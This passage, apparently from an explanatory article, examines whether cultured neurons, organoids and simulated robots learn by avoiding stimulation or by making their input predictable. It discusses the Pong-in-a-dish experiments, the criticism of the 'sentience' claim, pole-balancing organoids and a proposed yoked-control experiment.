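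| Chance of turning after pulses | Chance of turning after quiet | Plasticity | Empowerment of this robot | Most that any robot could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The robot in the last row has perfectly learned to turn when it senses pulses, but the flow from its actions to its readings is zero. Its first reading already determines its action and its next reading, so knowing the action adds no information. The robot could still act differently and get a different result. Its control in Klyubin and colleagues' sense, the maximum in the last column, is one bit in every case.

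The trade-off therefore applies to one agent's actual behaviour. The more its actions depend on what it has sensed, the less they can add to its later readings. This does not mean that having control over an input makes it harder to learn from.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever does nothing in the room at one end and fully determines the light in the room at the other. A hidden random process governs the lights when the lever does not. They argue that a mouse that stays where the lever works best gives up the chance to learn about this process. But if the mouse leaves the lever alone, the light there follows the same process as in every other room, so the mouse loses this chance only while it uses the lever.

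### Plasticity without learning

Plasticity in this sense also differs from learning. The robot that turned at every pulse might have had that reflex from the start, and even a thermostat has plasticity if the room's temperature varies unpredictably. An agent can also learn without plasticity. Abel and colleagues point out that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, where the history so far completely determines each observation. The observations add nothing to what someone who knows the earlier actions could already work out. A robot in such an environment could still get better at avoiding walls.

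Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, work out what an agent does if plasticity is its only goal. Their method scores each step by how much information the new state gives about the next action, given the previous state and action, and adds the discounted value of later steps. They prove that there is always a best policy that is deterministic, which makes the search easier.

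In their smallest example, with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Some empowerment was possible, because in one of the states the agent's action fully determined what came next. But this kind of empowerment is always zero under a deterministic policy, as in the last row of the table, because the agent's actions can be predicted from the states.

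A larger example is a grid with two rooms. In one room the agent can go where it likes, and in the other every action sends it to a random square. The agent headed for the random room, where its actions had no effect on where it landed, but it could respond to each unexpected new square. It had nothing lasting to learn there, because no square helped predict the next. Lucas and Precup do not recommend plasticity as a sole goal, and hope to combine it with empowerment and reward.

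Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that comes closer to measuring learning. It measures the flow from observations to an agent's internal state, such as its memory, instead of to its actions. If random pulses weaken a culture's connections until the pulses no longer affect its output, the flow to its actions falls to zero, but the pulses have still changed its internal state. This variant doesn't require control either. A robot that stores the result of a coin toss has one bit of flow into its memory, even if it can never affect the coin.

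## Control or predictability in later experiments on living neurons (2022–2026)

When a culture learns to stop its pulses, its input also becomes more predictable, because silence involves no uncertainty. The experiments in Haifa, Twente and Tokyo therefore cannot show whether the cultures learned because the pulses stopped or because their input became more predictable. According to LSA, neurons learn to produce outputs that end stimulation, whereas Karl Friston's free energy principle implies that they learn to produce outputs that make their input predictable.

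### Two explanations for one success

The surprise of an input is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the system's own model of the world assigns to that input. A pulse with a 50% chance of arriving carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits. If the model is accurate, the average surprise is the entropy of the input. Friston's principle holds that brains, like other systems that keep themselves separate from their surroundings, reduce variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. They can do this by improving their predictions or by acting to make the input fit their existing predictions.

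For a robot that gets irregular pulses near a wall, the two explanations lead to the same behaviour, since turning away ends both the pulses and the uncertainty. They differ if the pulses are perfectly regular, because LSA still favours turning away, while a robot that only had to avoid surprise could stay where it was. They also differ if stopping the pulses leads to something less predictable.

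Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, based a training method on the principle. If neurons avoid unpredictable input, experimenters should be able to shape their behaviour by following every mistake with unpredictable stimulation. Friston was a co-author, and most of the other authors worked at or with Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne.

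### Pong in a dish

The group grew roughly a million cortical cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. The cells controlled the paddle in a simple version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes delivered pulses that represented the ball. The electrode used indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. The program moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two other regions of the culture was firing more.

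After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second, and the game continued. After a miss, random electrodes pulsed at random times for four seconds, at twice the voltage and a rate of five pulses a second. Stimulation then stopped for four seconds, after which the ball set off in a random direction.

The main experiment included 101 twenty-minute sessions with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human ones. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. The average rally length, or number of hits before a miss, increased with both kinds of cell. It did not increase in dishes without cells, in a simulation where noise moved the paddle, or in cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation.

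If the tests paired the two parts of each session, their statistics imply an average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations for the mouse cells and 0.9 for the human cells. These are standard deviations of the gains, so if the gains followed a bell curve, roughly 73% of the mouse-cell sessions and 81% of the human-cell sessions would have shown some improvement. These estimates treat every session as independent, although each culture contributed about a dozen. The human cultures also started out worse than the dishes without cells, so part of their gain only made up that deficit. By the end they did better than all the controls on average rally length, but not on the number of long rallies.

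The improvement did not clearly last from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session.

### What silence after a miss should do

A follow-up experiment changed what happened after a miss. In the silent condition, all stimulation stopped for the same length of time before the ball restarted in a random direction. Hits no longer triggered a special stimulus. In the no-feedback condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on, so its path was the same whatever the culture did. This was an open loop, although the culture still received the ball's position.

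LSA predicts that cultures in the silent condition will learn to miss the ball, because missing stops the stimulation and hitting does not. The stimulus regulation principle also gives no reason to expect better play, because silence after a miss would preserve the arrangement of connections that produced it.

The free energy principle is harder to apply here because the silence after a miss is perfectly predictable, which favours missing, but the random restart is not. Kagan and colleagues argue that a miss is therefore less predictable overall than continued play. If so, the cultures should learn to hit, though less strongly than in the standard game, where the random pulses after a miss add much more uncertainty. If the rate of five pulses a second is the total across all eight electrodes, the choice of electrode alone adds three bits per pulse, or 60 bits over the 20 pulses that follow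 each miss.

The table compares these predictions with the results.

| What follows a miss | LSA predicts | Free energy principle predicts | Rally length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pulses, a pause and a random restart | Depends on how the pulses are counted | Clear improvement | Rose during the session |
| Silence and a random restart | More misses | Some improvement, if the restart outweighs the silence | No significant rise, but longer than without feedback in the last 15 minutes |
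| The ball carries on | No change | No change | No significant rise |

Nothing suggests that the cultures learned to miss in the silent condition, which counts against LSA, but they did not clearly learn to hit either. Their advantage over the no-feedback cultures was small, and the two groups played different games. The ball restarted after each miss in the silent condition but followed a single path for the whole session in the no-feedback condition, which could make hits more or less common without any learning. Kagan and colleagues scored each culture against its own sessions at rest, which accounts for differences between cultures but not necessarily between games.

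LSA also has trouble explaining learning in the standard game. Pulses arrive every 25 milliseconds just before the ball reaches the paddle, every 10 milliseconds in a burst after a hit, and every 200 milliseconds on average after a miss. Under the Tokyo group's STDP rule, the burst should weaken the connections that produced the last movement before a hit, while the pulses after a miss should not. The cultures improved anyway. A defender of LSA could reply that the paddle's position depends on several seconds of firing, so no single spike decides a hit or a miss and the loop is too slow for STDP. But then LSA makes no prediction about Pong, and something else must explain the improvement.

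The effect of the feedback need not come from its predictability, because the stimuli after hits and misses also differed in voltage, rate, duration and whether the electrodes fired together. In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* (2022), the neuroscientist Takuya Isomura says it is not yet clear whether the neurons were creating a predictable environment or responding to another aspect of the signals. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that the random pulses may destabilise connections while the regular ones stabilise them. This is close to the blind search that could explain Shahaf and Marom's results, with strong pulses disrupting the network after each failure but not after a success.

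The researchers also used the entropy of the neurons' firing as an indirect measure of surprise. It rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But when they divided it by the number of spikes, it rose even more after silence, which should have been less surprising. The division may explain this, because entropy per spike rises when neurons fire less often. If the chance of a spike in a short time window falls from 10% to 1%, for example, it rises from 4.7 to 8.1 bits. Either way, entropy per spike is a poor measure of how surprising the input was, and Kagan and colleagues call these results supportive but not conclusive.

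They also acknowledge that the stimulation differed between their conditions, and they propose experiments with stimulation "decoupled from the environment". One way to do this would be to yoke a culture to another culture's game, so that it receives the same stimulation but cannot influence it. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that feedback after hits and misses improved play, but not whether the same stimulation would have changed the cultures' firing similarly without their control over it.

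### The dispute over "sentience"

The published criticism was mostly about the study's language. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". They wrote that the scientific community's negative reaction was legitimate.

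Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense and had meant it to sound less grand rather than more. Their original article defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They denied overselling the work, conceded that they had left out earlier studies the critics named, and proposed that articles on such subjects include glossaries.

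By that definition, the Tokyo group's simulated networks of 100 neurons would probably be sentient too, and so might the pond organism *Stentor*. The definition is too broad to support what most readers would take the title to mean. However, whether the rallies became longer does not depend on whether the cultures are called sentient. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) accepted that the dishes of neurons had changed their responses, and described these as "simple" circuit responses rather than science-fiction intelligence.

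### Organoids that balance a pole

A rising score in a closed loop does not prove that neurons have learned. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (2024), Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite a study in which a hydrogel, a soft, water-filled material with no cells, got better at Pong. They take it as a warning that proper controls are needed.

Their own experiments used mouse brain organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Each organoid had to balance a virtual pole on a cart, a task like the one Klyubin and colleagues had used to test empowerment. The rate of pulses at two places in the organoid gave the pole's angle, and the firing of neurons at two other places pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The organoids practised for 15 minutes at a time, usually with 45 minutes of rest in between.

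The training signals went to other neurons, and only after an attempt had ended. They came when the average time of the last five attempts fell below that of the last twenty. The researchers compared three conditions:

- no training signal at all
- pulses to five neurons in a random order
- pulses to a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement learning program, which favoured pairs whose earlier use had preceded an improvement

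A practice period counted as proficient if the organoid's better attempts lasted more than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of results from a program that pushed the cart at random. When the researchers alternated the conditions, organoids were proficient in 2.3% of 131 periods without training signals, 4.4% of 68 with random signals, and 22.8% of 92 with chosen signals. In separate experiments that used only chosen signals, they were proficient in 45% of periods.

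The study appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2026. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), compares 46% for chosen signals with 4.5% for random ones. If these figures have the same origin as those in the preprint, they come from different kinds of experiment, and the comparison within the alternating experiments is fairer. That comparison shows a fivefold difference rather than a tenfold one. Even this comparison treats practice periods as independent, although there were only 16 organoids and their performance rose and fell over several hours.

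The loop stayed closed in all three conditions, because the organoid always controlled the pole and, through it, the pulses that reported the pole's angle. Without training signals, the organoid gained very little proficiency, so a closed loop was not enough. The random signals also depended on the organoid's performance, because it could avoid them by improving. They helped slightly, which fits both LSA and the free energy principle, but also fits the possibility that stimulation makes an organoid more active regardless of when it comes. A condition with signals that did not depend on performance would have tested this possibility.

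The chosen signals worked much better than the random ones, which counts against the idea that neurons learn more when failure has a less predictable result. The random signals were much less predictable because, with ten neurons available for training, there are 30,240 ordered patterns of five but only 90 ordered pairs. The two kinds of signal also differed in the number of neurons they stimulated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predictability.

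STDP offers a simpler explanation for why the chosen pairs could work. The two pulses came 10 milliseconds apart, close enough for STDP to strengthen a connection from one neuron to the other, whether or not anything stops afterwards. Pairs of closely timed pulses were also the only procedure that produced more than drift in Wagenaar and colleagues' cultures. On this explanation, the program did much of the learning by recording which changes to the tissue had helped and repeating them, while the organoid only had to be changeable. The change was also brief, since performance fell back to its starting level during the 45-minute rest, according to UC Santa Cruz.

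By 2026, researchers had moved from Pong to the shooting game Doom in experiments with brain cells on a chip. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* questions the Doom demonstration and describes the random pulses in the earlier Pong experiment as a sort of punishment. A comparison with cells whose stimulation did not depend on their play would help show whether the cells learned to play Doom. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) deliberately used an open loop, in which organoids received patterns of pulses based on touch sensors but could not influence those pulses. The researchers present this as a study of encoding and decoding, and say that only closed-loop experiments could establish whether feedback leads to adaptive change.

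### Robots that avoid their own noise

*Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli* (2022), a simulation study from the University of Auckland, examines whether an agent has to predict the inputs it causes itself, such as the sound of its own footsteps, in order to cope with them. In the classical account, the brain predicts these inputs from its commands to the muscles and subtracts them from what it senses. This would explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves.

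The simulated robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a network of ten artificial neurons, and its task was to get close to a light. Each motor interfered with the sensor on its own side. The network received

s′ = (1 − λ)s + λψ(m)

where s is the true light reading, m is the motor's activity, ψ is the interference and λ is its share of the total, set at one half. In one version, ψ was close to 1 when the motor ran at more than half power in either direction, and close to 0 otherwise. With a true reading of 0.2, the network would receive 0.6 from a fast motor and 0.1 from a slow one. A network that knew what its motor was doing could subtract the interference exactly and drive at full speed.

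The researchers evolved the robots rather than training them, using an algorithm that repeatedly compared two networks and replaced the worse one with a mutated copy of the better. It began with networks that had already evolved to find the light without interference. The score rewarded speed, so predicting the interference and subtracting it should have been the best solution. The best evolved robot instead ran its left motor at 32% to 42% of full power, just slow enough to keep the left sensor clear. Its ancestor had typically run the same motor at 82%.

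Two other versions used interference that a moving robot could not escape. In one, the interference was the square of the motor's activity, and in the other it was a wave whose frequency depended on that activity. The evolved robots again changed their behaviour to shape the interference, and some made use of it. The researchers found no robots that predicted the interference and subtracted it.

Like networks with LSA, these robots dealt with an unwanted input by acting, but this behavior evolved, and no robot learned during its life. The failure to find a predictive solution is only weak evidence against prediction, because evolutionary algorithms often settle on the nearest workable solution, and here they started from networks that had never needed to predict interference. The result shows that an agent can cope with an input it controls without an internal model of that input, even when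 the input is fully predictable.

It does not refute the free energy principle, which allows for action as well as better predictions. All the interference was both controllable and predictable, so the simulation could not show which property mattered.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment can distinguish LSA from the free energy principle only if the more controllable stimulus is the less predictable one. For example, it could give a culture a choice between a predictable stimulus that the culture cannot stop and an unpredictable one that it can.

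Suppose a group of input neurons receives a pulse every 25 milliseconds, the fastest rate that the Pong cultures received from the ball. The experimenters choose two groups of output neurons, A and B. If enough neurons in A fire together, the pulses continue at the same rate for the next two seconds, whatever the culture does. If enough neurons in B fire together, the pulses stop immediately for a fifth of a second, then return at random moments for the rest of the two seconds. Either way, the culture receives 80 pulses of the same voltage at the same electrodes, so the amount of stimulation is equal.

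LSA predicts that B will become more active. Under the Tokyo group's symmetric STDP rule, if an output neuron fires 5 milliseconds after a pulse, its connection from the input neuron strengthens by 0.077. After A fires, the next pulse arrives 20 milliseconds later and weakens the connection by 0.036. After B fires, no pulse arrives soon enough to weaken the connection noticeably, so B's connection grows almost twice as fast as A's. The free energy principle predicts that A will become more active, because A keeps the input regular and B makes it uncertain.

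Each culture would need a yoked partner that receives the same pulses and pauses but has no control over them. If B became more active in the partners too, the cause would be the pattern of pulses and pauses rather than control over it. The experimenters should also swap the roles of A and B halfway through. The higher activity would then move to the other group of neurons if the culture had a real preference, and stay where it was if that group merely happened to be more active.

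A shift towards A would still be ambiguous if the living culture had learned to cancel the regular pulses by silencing its own input neurons, as the simulated networks of Masumori and colleagues did. The rest of the network would then avoid stimulation as well as surprise, so both the free energy principle and LSA could explain the shift. The experimenters would therefore have to record from the input neurons throughout. A shift towards A while those neurons still responded to every pulse would favour the free energy principle, and a shift towards B would favour LSA.
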